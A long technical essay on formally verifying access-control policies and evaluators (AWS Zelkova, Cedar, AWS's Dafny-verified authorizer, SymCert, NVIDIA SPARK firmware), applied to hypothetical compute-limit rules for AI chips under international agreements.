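            allow  tas       read  cs240/Exam.pdf, cs240/Answer.pdf

Policy Y    allow  anyone    read  cs240/*
            deny   students  read  cs240/Answer.pdf
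```

Zelkova represents a request by variables, here `p` for the principal, `a` for the action and `r` for the resource. The policies become:

```
X:      (p = students AND a = read AND r = cs240/Exam.pdf)
     OR (p = tas      AND a = read AND (r = cs240/Exam.pdf

OR r = cs240/Answer.pdf))

Y:          (a = read AND r starts with cs240/)
    AND NOT (p = students AND a = read AND r = cs240/Answer.pdf)
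```

The translation joins the "allow" statements with OR and then excludes any request that a "deny" statement matches. The resulting formula is true for exactly the requests that the policy allows.

Each condition adds two more variables, one for whether the request contains a given value and one for the value itself. Separating them matters when, for example, a customer wants a message queue to accept messages only from a source called `mytopic`. The operator `ArnEquals` requires the request to contain a source and that source to be `mytopic`, whereas `ForAllValues:ArnEquals` requires the source to be `mytopic` only if the request contains one. A policy with the second operator therefore lets anyone in the world send messages by leaving the source out. A simple search for policies without restrictions would pass both versions, but Zelkova correctly reports that the second is open to the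 world. A chip rule could have the same flaw if it restricted the locations that a workload may report without requiring it to report one.

The AWS language can compare numbers but not add them. To express the ten-line evaluator's rule in it, an engineer would have to compute `used + ops` beforehand and supply the total in the request. Analyzing the policy then wouldn't reveal that the sum had wrapped around. Each query also concerns a single request, so Zelkova can't track a usage count from one workload to the next.

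### Comparing two policies

Policy A is no more permissive than policy B if B allows every request that A allows. To check this, Zelkova has the solvers look for an exception:

```
A allows the request   AND   B does not allow the request
```

If this formula is unsatisfiable (no values make it true), A is no more permissive than B. Otherwise, the values a solver finds describe a request that A allows and B doesn't. The "no loosening" certificate for chip policies would prove the same formula unsatisfiable, with the new policy as A and the current one as B.

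In the university example, X is no more permissive than Y. Y allows everyone to read everything in the `cs240` folder, except that students can't read the answers, and X doesn't let students read the answers either. The reverse comparison fails. A solver could return this request:

```
p = visitor     a = read     r = cs240/Answer.pdf
```

| Statement | Does it match? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Y, allow anyone | Yes | The file name starts with `cs240/` |
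| Y, deny students | No | The visitor is not a student |
| X, allow students | No | The visitor is not a student |
| X, allow tas | No | The visitor is not a teaching assistant |

So Y allows the request and X doesn't. Y hides the answers from logged-in students but leaves them open to everybody else on the internet, including students who haven't logged in. The wildcard also exposes files that whoever wrote Y may not have had in mind, such as a class list.

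Zelkova compares two policies in both directions, so it can report that one is more permissive than the other, less permissive, equivalent or incomparable. The 2018 version gave users only this result. Backes and colleagues planned to add the solver's example request, which would show people why a check had failed.

Users can also write a security property as a policy and run the same comparison, so they don't need to learn a separate mathematical language. Suppose the university wants people to read its files only from its own network. An administrator writes a policy that allows reading from that network and allows all other actions from anywhere. Any policy no more permissive than this one has the property.

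A policy that allows nothing satisfies every upper bound, so policies also need to be compared with a lower bound to check that they allow at least what people need. AWS runs this kind of check when customers start using GuardDuty, its threat-detection service, which can't work without certain permissions. The parties to a chip agreement would want both bounds, since a government could otherwise propose an update that passed every safety check but disabled its rival's accelerators.

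### Why wildcards make the problem hard

Zelkova solves a PSPACE-complete problem. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody has found such a method.

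Backes and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the wildcards `*` and `?`, where `?` stands for exactly one character. These are powerful enough for a policy to describe the run of a small computer. Imagine a file name that lists successive snapshots of the computer's memory, each *n* characters long. The content of a memory cell in one snapshot depends only on that cell and its two neighbours in the snapshot before. Any error in the list therefore consists of three characters and, after a gap of *n* − 2 characters, a fourth that should not follow from them. A pattern can match each such error:

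```
*  (three characters)  (n − 2 question marks)  (wrong character)  *
```

The policy has a "deny" statement for every possible error and a single "allow" statement for names that begin with the starting snapshot and later contain a mark for "finished". It allows a request only if the computer would finish its task. Deciding whether the policy allows anything can therefore be as hard as predicting the result of any computation that fits in *n* cells.

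Even short patterns can be too hard for a solver. Z3 and CVC4, two leading SMT solvers, both failed to determine whether any text matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. No text does, because the first pattern requires four b's after the a and the second only three. The team therefore extended Z3 with an older method that turns each pattern into a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads text one character at a time. In a million random checks where a matching request existed, the extension was the fastest solver only 525 times, but in some of those cases the others never finished.

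### When no solver answers in time

Zelkova runs several solvers in parallel and uses the first answer. By 2025 these were Z3, CVC4, CVC4's successor cvc5, and NFA2SAT, which specialises in text patterns. Keeping CVC4 alongside cvc5 makes sense because, according to *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*, a change to a solver's code helps about 80% of the time and makes things worse the other 20%.

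If no solver finishes within the time limit, or if the policy uses a feature that Zelkova can't handle, Zelkova returns "unknown". Each AWS service decides how to handle that result. The check for public access treats "unknown" as public and blocks the policy. This protects secrets, but after a solver update it can lock legitimate users out of their own data even though nobody has changed the policy.

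The negotiators of a chip agreement could avoid most of this trouble. AWS has to analyse whatever its customers write, but negotiators could design a language without wildcards, identify chips by number, and refuse to sign any policy that their solvers can't analyse.

In practice, timeouts are rare. Backes and colleagues found that Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. AWS services then called it between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. In *Zelkova*, a later talk, Dunham, the head of the team responsible, reported more than a billion SMT queries a day. Whalen's *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* also gives a figure of over a billion solver calls a day, but that covers work across AWS, including checks of networks, code and hardware. The article on Amazon's academic collaboration gives about a billion a day for cvc5 alone,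 again across several products. None of these figures is a number of policies, because one analysis can involve many queries.

### Counting addresses to define "public"

AWS's Block Public Access feature can stop customers from attaching a public policy to their data by accident. It has to work with one click, so AWS needed a definition of "public" that requires no information from the customer. Roughly, a policy is public if it could give access to anyone outside the few trusted entities it names, such as accounts or networks.

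IP addresses don't fit this definition well. One company may own 16 million of them, so a long list of addresses can still describe a single trusted entity. But a few hundred blocks of that size cover the whole internet. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) reports that AWS set the threshold at 2^24, or 16,777,216 addresses, after talking to customers. A policy counts as public if it allows access from more addresses than that after the check has removed the other trusted entities.

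An SMT solver searches for one solution and does not normally count how many exist. Because testing every address separately would take far too long, D'Antoni and colleagues divide the addresses into groups that the policy treats identically. In their example, a user named Alice may connect from addresses beginning with 14 or 15, and a user named Bob from those beginning with 20 or 21. Another statement denies all requests from addresses beginning with 14. AWS does not assign usernames, so the names Alice and Bob don't make these users trusted entities.

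| First part of the address | Number of addresses | Can anyone get access? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16,777,216 | No |
| 15 | 16,777,216 | Yes, Alice |
| 20 or 21 | 33,554,432 | Yes, Bob |

The policy treats all the addresses in a row the same way, so the formula needs to test only one address per row. It then adds up the sizes of the rows with access. The total is 50,331,648, which makes the policy public. Alice's addresses alone would not make it public, because their number equals the threshold but does not exceed it.

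NFA2SAT doesn't support addition, so the team also wrote a version without it. A preparatory step lists the smallest combinations of rows that exceed the threshold, and the solver then checks whether the policy allows every row in at least one of them. The team tested both versions on 700,000 policies, with a three-second limit per policy. The version with addition timed out on 13 policies and the version without it on seven. Both took eight milliseconds on average.

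The same method could show that a licence covers no more than an agreed number of accelerators, provided the licence identifies them by ranges of serial numbers. The agreed number would still be a political choice, just as AWS's threshold was a judgement about what its customers mean by "public".

### Listing who has access

Someone has to state a property before Zelkova can check it. In *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk at the cloud-security conference fwd:cloudsec, Kaushik (2022) warned that verification is only as strong as its specification, and that comparing policies is an awkward way to express broad requirements. AWS's engineers had encountered the same difficulty, since customers had to work out which properties mattered to them, write these as queries and interpret the results.

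*Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, 2020) therefore replaced the question "is this policy correct?" with "who has access?". Its algorithm produces a short list of findings, each describing a group of requests that can get access. People then check the list for any access they did not intend.

Take a policy with three statements. The first allows requests from networks A and B. The second allows requests from organisation 2. The third denies requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1. A table can show the effect of all three together:

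| | Organisation 1 | Organisation 2 | Any other organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network A** | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| **Network B** | Allowed | Denied | Denied |
| **Any other network** | Denied | Allowed | Denied |

Five of the nine combinations have access, but three findings are enough to describe them: network A, organisation 2, and network B together with organisation 1.

The algorithm starts with the broadest possible finding, "everyone", and uses Zelkova to check whether a request from an unnamed network and an unnamed organisation gets access. It doesn't, so "everyone" is too broad. The algorithm then tries each network and each organisation by itself. A request from network A gets access even if its organisation is unnamed, so "network A" becomes a finding and doesn't need to be split by organisation. "Organisation 2" becomes a finding for the same reason. Network B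 and organisation 1 each fail this test, so the algorithm tries them together. That combination has access, so it becomes the last finding. The search takes six queries instead of nine, and the reduction can be much larger when a policy restricts many features of a request.

The findings are sound, meaning that every request the policy allows belongs to at least one of them. A reviewer who accepts every finding has therefore accepted everything the policy allows. But the findings can include requests that the policy denies, such as those from organisation 2 through network B. Describing these exceptions would make the list more exact but harder to read.

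AWS has offered these summaries since December 2019 in a service called IAM Access Analyzer. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues tested the algorithm on 165 of the more complicated policies in a random sample. For 64% of them, the summary contained at most a fifth of the possible findings. The algorithm took less than 430 milliseconds per finding on all but one policy.

For a chip agreement, each government could generate such a list from a proposed policy and have its own experts read it. They would have to do this before signing, because a finding can take up to 30 minutes to appear after a policy changes, according to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, and a harmful rule would already be in force by then. The list wouldn't expose a loophole in how a term is defined, such as a definition of "workload" that lets developers split up a training run.

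### Does the formula match the service?

AWS's claim on its security blog that "Other techniques guess and check, but Zelkova knows" holds only if Zelkova's formulas match what AWS's evaluator does. If engineers misunderstood an operator when they wrote the translation from policies to formulas, Zelkova could prove that a policy blocks a request even though the evaluator allows it.

One source of disagreement is that AWS often applies several policies to a request, while Zelkova was built to analyse one at a time. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an identity called Ace, in account 111, tries to read a photo owned by account 222. The photo's policy allows account 111 to read it, and Ace's own policy allows Ace to read it. AWS grants the request because account 222 has let account 111 choose which of its own members get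 access.

Analysing the two policies separately gives the wrong answer. The photo's policy mentions account 111 but not Ace, so Zelkova would report that it doesn't allow Ace's request. Barnett and colleagues built a tool that analyses the photo's policy twice, once with Ace as the principal and once with account 111. The tool reports that Ace has access if either version allows the request, Ace's own policy also allows it, and nothing denies it. A governance engine would need similar care if it combined rules from a treaty, a national regulator and the chip's owner.

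The team checked whether their model matched the real service by comparing it with the evaluator's Java code on about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests. The two agreed every time. A third program, which the team wrote to follow AWS's public documentation, gave wrong answers in two unusual cases, and AWS changed the documentation as a result. Parties that built an analyser from a written description of a governance engine could easily make similar errors.

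The 1,500 tests cover how policies of different types can combine, but not the many ways of writing a single policy, because the team relied on Zelkova's existing translation for that part. Years of heavy use and testing make serious errors in that translation unlikely, but nobody has published a proof that it is correct. Engineers have proved the corresponding translation correct for Cedar, a newer AWS policy language.

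The new tool handles about two million requests a week inside Amazon and answers half of them within 182 milliseconds. One internal team uses it to find every identity that could reach sensitive customer data. Customers can get a related analysis through Access Analyzer. According to AWS (2025), Access Analyzer now considers four types of policy when it reports who inside an organisation has access to a resource.

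### Is this much rigour necessary?

Kaushik encouraged companies to use tools like Zelkova, but argued that their formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for cloud policies. That may be right for many customers. In D'Antoni and colleagues' sample, a simplification step settled about two thirds of the policies without the counting method. A company with a few short policies could learn most of what it needs by testing some requests and looking for obvious mistakes.

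Simple searches are less reliable when statements interact, as in the example with two networks, or when an operator has an unexpected meaning, as with the message queue. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes how Stedi, a software company, built its own analyser on Z3 to show that its employees could never read customers' data. The engineers expected one check to find three identities that could read and write files. The analyser found those three and flagged a fourth that could read files but not write them.

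A chip agreement needs more rigour than most cloud policies because at least one party may be searching for a loophole. If testing missed one, that party could exploit it for as long as the policy lasts. The analysis also takes less work than a proof about the evaluator, since engineers write the translation once and a solver then analyses each new policy.

Stedi and Kaushik both based their analysers on the 2018 paper, so governments could probably write their own instead of sharing one. The quality would vary, though. Stedi's analyser, for example, ignores conditions, and the trap in the message-queue policy is in a condition. Stedi's analyser typically took 58 milliseconds to compare randomly generated policies, but the slowest of a thousand comparisons took over 12 seconds, and the engineers saw others take a minute or more.

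If one government's analyser found a forbidden request that another's had missed, the parties could settle the disagreement by running it through the evaluator. A result of "no such request exists" is harder to confirm, because several analysers could all misread the same operator or use the same faulty solver. Winterer and Su (2024) show that even cvc5 has had a critical soundness bug.

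## How were the policy evaluators of Cedar and AWS verified?

AWS's engineers have proved properties of two policy evaluators. One is for Cedar, an open-source policy language that they designed with automatic analysis in mind. The other controls access to AWS itself, and they rewrote it in a programming language built for proofs. However, nobody has published a proof that Zelkova's formulas match the AWS evaluator.

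Companies use Cedar to keep an application's access rules separate from the rest of its code. AWS also applies it to AI agents. Its *Prove it part 2* describes a product in which a gateway checks Cedar policies before an agent can use any tool.

### What Cedar leaves out

As Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, explain, a Cedar request has a principal, an action and a resource, like a request in AWS's older language. It also has a context, which is a record of further facts, such as the time. The rule from the ten-line evaluator could look like this:

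```
permit (principal, action == Action::"run", resource)
when { context.now < datetime("2027-06-01") };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"run", resource)
when { context.used + context.ops >= 1000000000000000000 };
```

A policy applies to a request if all its conditions are true. Cedar allows the request if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does. Here, anyone may run a workload until the licence expires, unless the workload would take the count to the limit.

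The limit in the forbid policy is 10^18 rather than 10^26 because Cedar's integers are signed and 64 bits long. According to Cedar's documentation, the largest is 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, and 10^26 is about 11 million times that. The policy therefore counts in units of 10^8 operations, and the engine has to round each workload up to a whole unit. The rounding makes no practical difference, because an H100 performs 10^8 operations in about 50 nanoseconds. Cedar's source code lets developers substitute a different integer type, but the translation to formulas that Cutler and colleagues describe uses 64 bits, so the proofs about that translation would need changes.

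Cedar can describe more than AWS's older language. It can add numbers, and its principals and resources can have attributes and belong to nested groups. Cutler and colleagues otherwise kept the language small. Cedar has no general loops, so evaluation always ends. Its policies can't change data, so their order doesn't matter. This also means a governance engine would have to update the usage count itself. In the 2024 version, a policy could multiply a number only by a constant, which avoids multiplying two unknowns, a difficult case for solvers.

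These restrictions also make common questions about policies decidable, which means that some procedure always reaches the right answer in finite time. The main obstacle was Cedar's rule that no group may contain itself, even indirectly, so team A can't be in team B while B is in A. Unless the solver is given this rule, it may report a violation that depends on such a circle. But stating the rule in general form, for all possible teams, makes the problem undecidable.

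Cutler and colleagues instead rely on the fact that a policy can access only a limited number of entities, such as the principal and any teams it names. They state the requirement separately for each of these entities, which is enough to exclude false alarms and keeps the problem decidable.

A decidable problem can still take a long time to solve. Cedar has the `*` wildcard, which helped make Zelkova's problem so hard. But in the three example applications that Cutler and colleagues tested, answering a question took 75 milliseconds on average.

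### The theorems and their exceptions

The team built Cedar twice. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe a model in Lean, which serves as the specification, and a separate program in Rust for applications to use. The part of the model that makes the final decision is very short. In simplified form:

```
forbids = the forbid policies that apply
permits = the permit policies that apply
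if forbids is empty and permits is not empty
then Allow
else Deny
```

The team proved these theorems about the model:

| Theorem | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Deny by default | If no permit policy applies, the decision is Deny |
| Forbid overrides permit | If any forbid policy applies, the decision is Deny |
| Order independence | Reordering or repeating policies never changes the decision |
| Sound slicing | Evaluating only the policies relevant to a request gives the same decision as evaluating all of them |
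| Validation soundness | A policy that passes the type checker never causes a type error |
| Termination | Every function in the model finishes |

People still have to read the model, because one that denied every request would satisfy the first four theorems. The model is short enough to make this feasible. The model of the evaluator (which tests single policies) and the authorizer (which combines the results) has 897 lines, and the proofs have 347. The Rust code for the same two components has 4,877 lines, partly because it includes optimisations and helpful error messages.

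The type checker was much harder to verify, with 4,686 lines of proof for a 532-line model. The checker compares a policy with a schema, in which a developer lists the kinds of principal, action and resource and the attributes of each. It can then report mistakes such as comparing a name with a number or misspelling an attribute (`numberOfLatpops`, in an example from Cedar's documentation).

The soundness theorem for Cedar's validator holds only if the request and the stored data match the schema and every entity that the policy or the request mentions exists. The theorem covers only type errors, so a policy that passes validation can still fail if a sum is too large for a 64-bit integer. Cedar's documentation on operators therefore claims only that such policies avoid "most kinds of evaluation error".

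While working on the proofs, the team found four bugs in the type checker. One made it run forever on certain inputs. The team discovered this bug when they tried to prove that the type checker always finishes, a proof Lean requires for recursive functions. Random testing had missed it because the inputs that trigger it are extremely rare.

### Comparing the Rust code with the model

The team has proved nothing about the Rust program that applications run. Disselkoen and colleagues considered two ways to close this gap. The first was to write the whole product in Lean and use the C code that Lean generates, but few programmers know Lean, it lacks many useful libraries, and the generated code is hard to debug. The second was to verify the Rust code directly, but in 2024 the tools for this could not handle much of Rust's standard library.

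They chose differential testing instead, which Csmith applies to compilers. Every day, a test program runs both versions on millions of generated policies, requests and sets of data, with six hours for each kind of test.

The generator creates a schema first, then data that fits the schema, and then policies and requests that use the data. If it chose each part independently, most policies would refer to things that don't exist, and the tests would mainly exercise error-handling code. The team still found that 35.5% of the conditions it produced were just "true" or "false", so they added another generator, which reduced the share to 9.7%.

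Testing had found 21 bugs by 2024. Ten were differences between the Rust code and the Lean model, and sometimes the model was wrong. In one case, it rejected `::`, a valid internet address. In another, the code and the model measured the length of a text differently, because one "character" can consist of several bytes or symbols. The team decided that the length feature would confuse users too and removed it from the language. The team found the other 11 bugs by testing properties of the Rust code directly, for example that printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy. Six of these involved the parser, for which the team had written no Lean model.

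Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their tests missed. The most worrying was in the Rust version of `in`, the operator that determines whether someone belongs to a group. The generator had never produced an input that revealed it. The developers fixed this bug before they released Cedar as open source, but it shows that an error can survive millions of tests a day in a central part of the evaluator. An error that rare may never matter for most applications, but the owner of a governed chip could search the public source code for one.

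### AWS's engine, proven and then translated

AWS's own authorization engine makes more than a billion decisions a second for over 200 services. After about ten years, its developers found it increasingly hard to be sure that a change would not disrupt customers. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, 2025) describes how they replaced the engine over four years with one that behaves identically.

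They wrote the new engine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Programmers state what each piece of code should do, and Dafny turns these statements into formulas for an SMT solver. When the solver can't complete a proof, the programmers add intermediate steps.

The engine's wildcard matching illustrates the method. The specification is a short recursive function. When it reaches a `*` in the pattern, it tries both letting the star match no more characters and letting it match another one. This function is easy to read, but its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the length of the text. The production version uses loops and takes at most quadratic time. Half of its 220 lines exist only to help the proof and are removed during compilation. Dafny verifies that the two versions give the same result for every pattern and every text.

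The team then built a compiler that translates the Dafny program into Java, and AWS runs that Java code. Both this engine and Cedar's have a specification with proven properties, but they differ in how the specification is connected to the production code:

| | Cedar | AWS's engine |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the specification | Lean | Dafny |
| Production code | Rust, written by hand | Java, generated from a Dafny program |
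| Connection between the two | Differential testing | A proof as far as the Dafny program, then an unproven compiler |
| Specification and proofs | 7,387 lines | 11,570 lines |
| Production code, without tests | 15,693 lines, including the parser and type checker | 3,303 lines |

AWS's method gives more assurance, because a proof covers every input to the Dafny program. That assurance still depends on the new compiler, which, unlike CompCert, has not been proved correct. Chakarov and colleagues compared this compiler with Dafny's standard one on random programs and found several bugs. They also made the generated Java readable enough for the old engine's developers to review. The proof also depends on Dafny's verifier, the SMT solver and 1,557 lines that describe how Java's standard library behaves.

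Most of the difficulty came from the specification, for which the team had to reconstruct the old engine's behaviour from its code and documentation. They proved 52 properties of the specification, such as that a "deny" statement always prevails. Early tests against the old engine exposed 13 differences, and in 2023 the team found seven more by running the new engine alongside the old one on real requests. One of these arose because the team had left milliseconds out of dates and times, since a policy change takes seconds to spread through AWS anyway. The old engine included milliseconds, which occasionally changed a decision.

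All seven were errors or omissions in the specification rather than in the proofs or tools. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10^15 requests, equivalent to about 12 days of AWS's total traffic, and AWS switched to it in 2024. The designers of a governance engine could not repeat this test, because they would have no trusted older engine or years of real requests to compare with.

Specification, proofs and code took about a third of the effort, the compiler another third, and testing the rest. At first, small unrelated changes often caused the solver to fail on a proof that had worked before, which delayed releases by up to 14 days. The team reduced the number of unstable proofs from 41 to 4, mainly by writing out more proof steps by hand. In the module for handling text, this lengthened the proofs from 300 lines to 1,100.

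Verification let the engineers optimise the engine aggressively, because they could prove after each optimisation that its decisions had not changed. It is now about three times as fast as the old engine.

### Proving that the analysis matches the evaluator

In 2024, Cutler and colleagues had proved only on paper, and only for part of the language, that the formulas for analysing Cedar policies match the evaluator. Torlak completed a machine-checked proof in Lean for the full language in *SymCert* (2026).

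The component that turns policies into formulas is called the symbolic compiler. To show that it is correct, one has to prove that a formula gives the evaluator's answer whenever the values of an actual request replace its unknowns. Torlak divides this into two simpler properties. Take the condition `used < 10` and a request in which `used` is 7:

- If the symbolic compiler receives the value 7 instead of an unknown, it returns what the evaluator would return. Here, both return "true".
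- Substituting values before or after the translation gives the same result. Translating first produces the formula `used < 10`, and substituting 7 then gives "true" as well.

Together, these two properties imply that the formula always agrees with the evaluator, and proving this from them takes four lines of Lean. An earlier attempt to prove the agreement directly, in Dafny, produced about 8,000 hard-to-maintain lines and covered only part of the language.

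This is enough to trust a single formula, but an analysis also has to produce real counterexamples. A solver's answer describes the groups of every possible entity, and there are infinitely many. It can also contain impossible groupings among entities that the policy never uses. In Torlak's example of an online learning platform, the solver puts a category of courses inside itself.

SymCert repairs such answers. It keeps the solver's groups for the entities that the policy can read, removes all other entities from their groups, and produces a finite set of data and a request. Torlak proved that the result is always valid Cedar data and still violates the property. The analyses therefore never raise a false alarm, which makes them complete as well as sound. She describes Zelkova's translation as sound but not complete.

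The framework has 2,239 lines of model and 21,747 lines of proof, and took 663 hours, or about four months of full-time work for one person. Building on it takes much less time. In one working day, Torlak added and verified five analyses, which check whether a set of policies denies everything, allows everything, allows no more than another set, is equivalent to another set, or never allows the same request as another set. When Cedar gained dates and times, a developer who was new to Lean extended the proofs in eight days. The parties to a chip agreement could therefore probably add features to a language like Cedar without redoing most of its proofs.

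### What the analyses still take on trust

Torlak's theorems assume that the solver is correct. They also assume that there are no errors in the 566 lines of Lean code that write the formulas in the solver's input format, call the solver and read its answer. An error in the solver or this code could make an analysis report that a dangerous policy is safe.

TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes such an error in cvc5, the solver Torlak used for her measurements. The cause was a misplaced overflow check in the code for finite field arithmetic, which Cedar's formulas don't use. Cedar uses several other parts of the solver, including those for text, sets and fixed-size numbers.

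With certificates and a small verified checker, like Keel for eBPF, users would not have to trust the solver when it reports that no violation exists. For Cedar, the checker would need rules for text, sets and records as well as numbers. A chip agreement whose policies used only numbers and a short list of identifiers could probably use a much simpler checker.

AWS's production service doesn't run the Lean version of the analyser either. It runs a Rust rewrite, which its developers compare with the Lean version by daily random testing. The proof connects the Lean analyser to the Lean evaluator, but only tests connect either of them to the Rust programs that customers use. AWS therefore overstated what the proof shows when it announced the symbolic compiler's open-source release and claimed that the proof ensures that results "exactly match how your policies will behave in production". For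 a chip agreement, analysts could run the Lean version, since Torlak found it fast enough. On eight sets of example policies, the median query took less than 60 milliseconds.

### A correct evaluator and a rule that fails

The two chip policies shown earlier pass Cedar's type checker, but they contain a serious mistake. Suppose a chip has used half its budget, which is 5 × 10^17 units, and a developer requests workloads of different sizes before the licence expires:

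| Workload, in units | New total | Result of the forbid policy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^17 | 8 × 10^17 | Doesn't apply | Allow |
| 6 × 10^17 | 1.1 × 10^18 | Applies | Deny |
| 9 × 10^18 | 9.5 × 10^18, too large for Cedar | Error | Allow |

In the last row, the total exceeds the largest Cedar integer. Cedar stops evaluating the forbid policy, reports an error and decides without that policy, whereas the faulty ten-line evaluator wrapped the sum around to a small number. The permit policy still applies, so Cedar allows a workload nine times the size of the limit. Cedar's documentation warns that after an overflow, "a Forbid policy might unexpectedly fail to block access".

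All the theorems still hold here. A forbid policy overrides a permit policy only if it applies, and a policy that ends in an error does not apply. The type checker accepts the policy because adding two integers is a valid operation. A copy of Cedar's documentation on Context7 includes a similar case, `-9223372036854775807 - 2 + 3`, which overflows although the type checker accepts it. Differential testing can't reveal the mistake because the Rust code and the Lean model both correctly ignore the policy.

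Other errors can have the same effect. One Cloud Please describes a forbid policy that should block connections to an administrator's endpoint unless they come from a certain network. For outside connections, the application leaves out the field `viaAdminNetwork` instead of setting it to false. Reading the missing field causes an error, and Cedar allows the connection. The type checker would catch this mistake if the schema listed the field as optional, because it requires policies to check that an optional field exists before reading it. It has no similar rule for overflow.

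The drafters could have avoided the problem by putting the limit in the permit policy, as a condition that the total must be below 10^18. An overflow would then disable the permit policy, and Cedar would deny the request. But they would have had a good reason to prefer a forbid policy. According to Cedar's documentation, forbid policies override all permit policies, including any added later, so the parties to an agreement would want to use one for a fixed ceiling.

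Cedar's command-line tool can find the mistake by checking whether a policy "never produces runtime errors". The symbolic compiler's formulas represent an error as a separate result, alongside true and false, and the solver searches for a request that leads to it. According to Cedar's reference for the Lean code, the analysis returns such a request if one exists. For the forbid policy above, it could return a count of 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 and a workload of 1.

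Asking whether the two ways of writing the limit are equivalent would also reveal the mistake. They give different decisions only when the sum overflows, so any counterexample would be an instance of the mistake. But the drafters have to think to ask one of these questions, because the ordinary type check includes neither.

One way to repair the policy is to avoid the addition:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"run", resource)
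when {
    context.used < 0 || context.ops < 0 ||
    context.ops >= 1000000000000000000 ||
    context.used >= 1000000000000000000 - context.ops
};
```

Cedar evaluates these conditions in order and stops at the first that is true. It therefore reaches the subtraction only if the workload is at least zero and below the limit, so the result always fits in 64 bits and the check for errors now succeeds.

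The conditions about negative numbers fix a different fault, which the check for errors would have missed. Cedar's integers can be negative, so a developer could have declared a workload of −5 × 10^17 units and reset the chip's count to zero without causing an error. Analysis would have found this fault only if someone had stated that no policy may allow a negative workload.

The engine could also be stricter than Cedar and deny a request whenever a policy ends in an error. This would require no change to Cedar, which already returns a list of errors with each decision. Cedar's designers considered making this the default but decided against it, because an application with 100 working policies could suddenly refuse every request after someone added a faulty one. Cerbos, another policy engine, takes a middle course. From version 0.55, a "deny" rule that ends in an error blocks the request,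 while a faulty "allow" rule has no effect. For a governance engine this is probably the better choice, although a faulty update could then stop every accelerator that received it. The parties could guard against that by running the check for errors before they sign.

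## How far have proofs reached into chip firmware and processor designs?

Even a correct evaluator with a well-drafted rule depends on the firmware that loads it and the processor that runs it. On an AI accelerator, both come from the chip's maker. Current accelerators contain many small processors with their own firmware, and NVIDIA has applied proofs to some of that firmware.

### SPARK firmware on NVIDIA's GPUs

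In 2016 NVIDIA began replacing the control processors in its GPUs with ones based on RISC-V, an open instruction set. Each chipset has 10 to 40 of these cores, according to the abstract of *How to secure unique ecosystem shipping 1 billion+ cores?*, a 2025 DEF CON talk by two NVIDIA engineers.

Some cores in NVIDIA's H100 already do work that a guarantee processor would need to do. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that one core checks the signatures on firmware before starting it, another manages the GPU's resources, and a third decrypts and verifies incoming data. The GPU can also sign a report of its identity and security settings. But the only open-source part of this system is a driver that runs on the host computer, so outsiders can't inspect the firmware on the cores.

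NVIDIA writes some of its firmware in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for proof. Programmers can attach a contract to each function, and SPARK's tools try to prove automatically that the code fulfils it. A contract for the ten-line evaluator could look like this:

```
function Evaluate (P : Policy; Used, Ops : Count; Now : Time)
   return Decision
with Post =>
   (Evaluate'Result = Allow) =
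      (Now < P.Expiry and then Ops < P.Limit
       and then Used < P.Limit - Ops);
```

Developers can use SPARK without writing the part after `Post`. The tools then prove only that the code has no run-time errors, such as reading past the end of an array or dividing by zero. This would catch the wrap-around bug if `Count` were an ordinary integer, because Ada treats a result outside the type's range as an error. It would miss the bug if `Count` had one of Ada's "modular" types, which wrap around by definition. Like SafeJIT's theorem, such a proof could also be completed for an evaluator that always returned "allow".

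The part after `Post` states when the result should be "allow". Proving that the code meets this condition establishes functional correctness, and the evaluator that always returns "allow" would fail that proof. Neither proof covers hardware faults, which researchers have exploited to attack SPARK firmware.

Most public information about NVIDIA's proofs comes from AdaCore, which sells SPARK's tools. AdaCore's *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development*, with figures up to 2022, quotes several NVIDIA engineers. AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025) reports on the DEF CON talk. An unofficial summary of the talk's Black Hat version, *How to Secure Unique Ecosystem Shipping 1 Billion+ Cores?* (2025), mentions a separation kernel, which keeps programs apart as seL4 does. The claims differ by component:

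| Firmware | Claim | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot, firmware update and recovery | No overflows, off-by-one errors and similar faults | Varun Kumar, who manages GPU firmware security at NVIDIA |
| Critical parts of an embedded operating system | Same behaviour as a model | Cameron Buschardt, NVIDIA engineer |
| Root-of-trust applications | Conformance to a specification | AdaCore's summary |
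| Selected modules on the RISC-V cores | No overflows or out-of-range memory accesses | AdaCore's article on the talk |
| Separation kernel, written in SPARK | "Formally verified" | The unofficial summary |

The claim about the separation kernel is the hardest to assess, because the summary doesn't explain what "formally verified" covers. AdaCore's earlier account mentions only verified components of an isolation kernel, so the proof may not extend to the whole kernel. None of these sources provides a specification that outsiders could compare with seL4's. NVIDIA has most likely proved a fair amount of firmware free of run-time errors and proved functional correctness for a few critical parts.

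SPARK code can call routines written in C, which lets a company convert its firmware gradually. Marko Mitic, one of the NVIDIA speakers, explains that SPARK proves the conditions for such a call hold, but developers have to test what the routine returns. If a SPARK evaluator used a C routine to read the usage count, the evaluator's proof would depend on that routine returning the right number.

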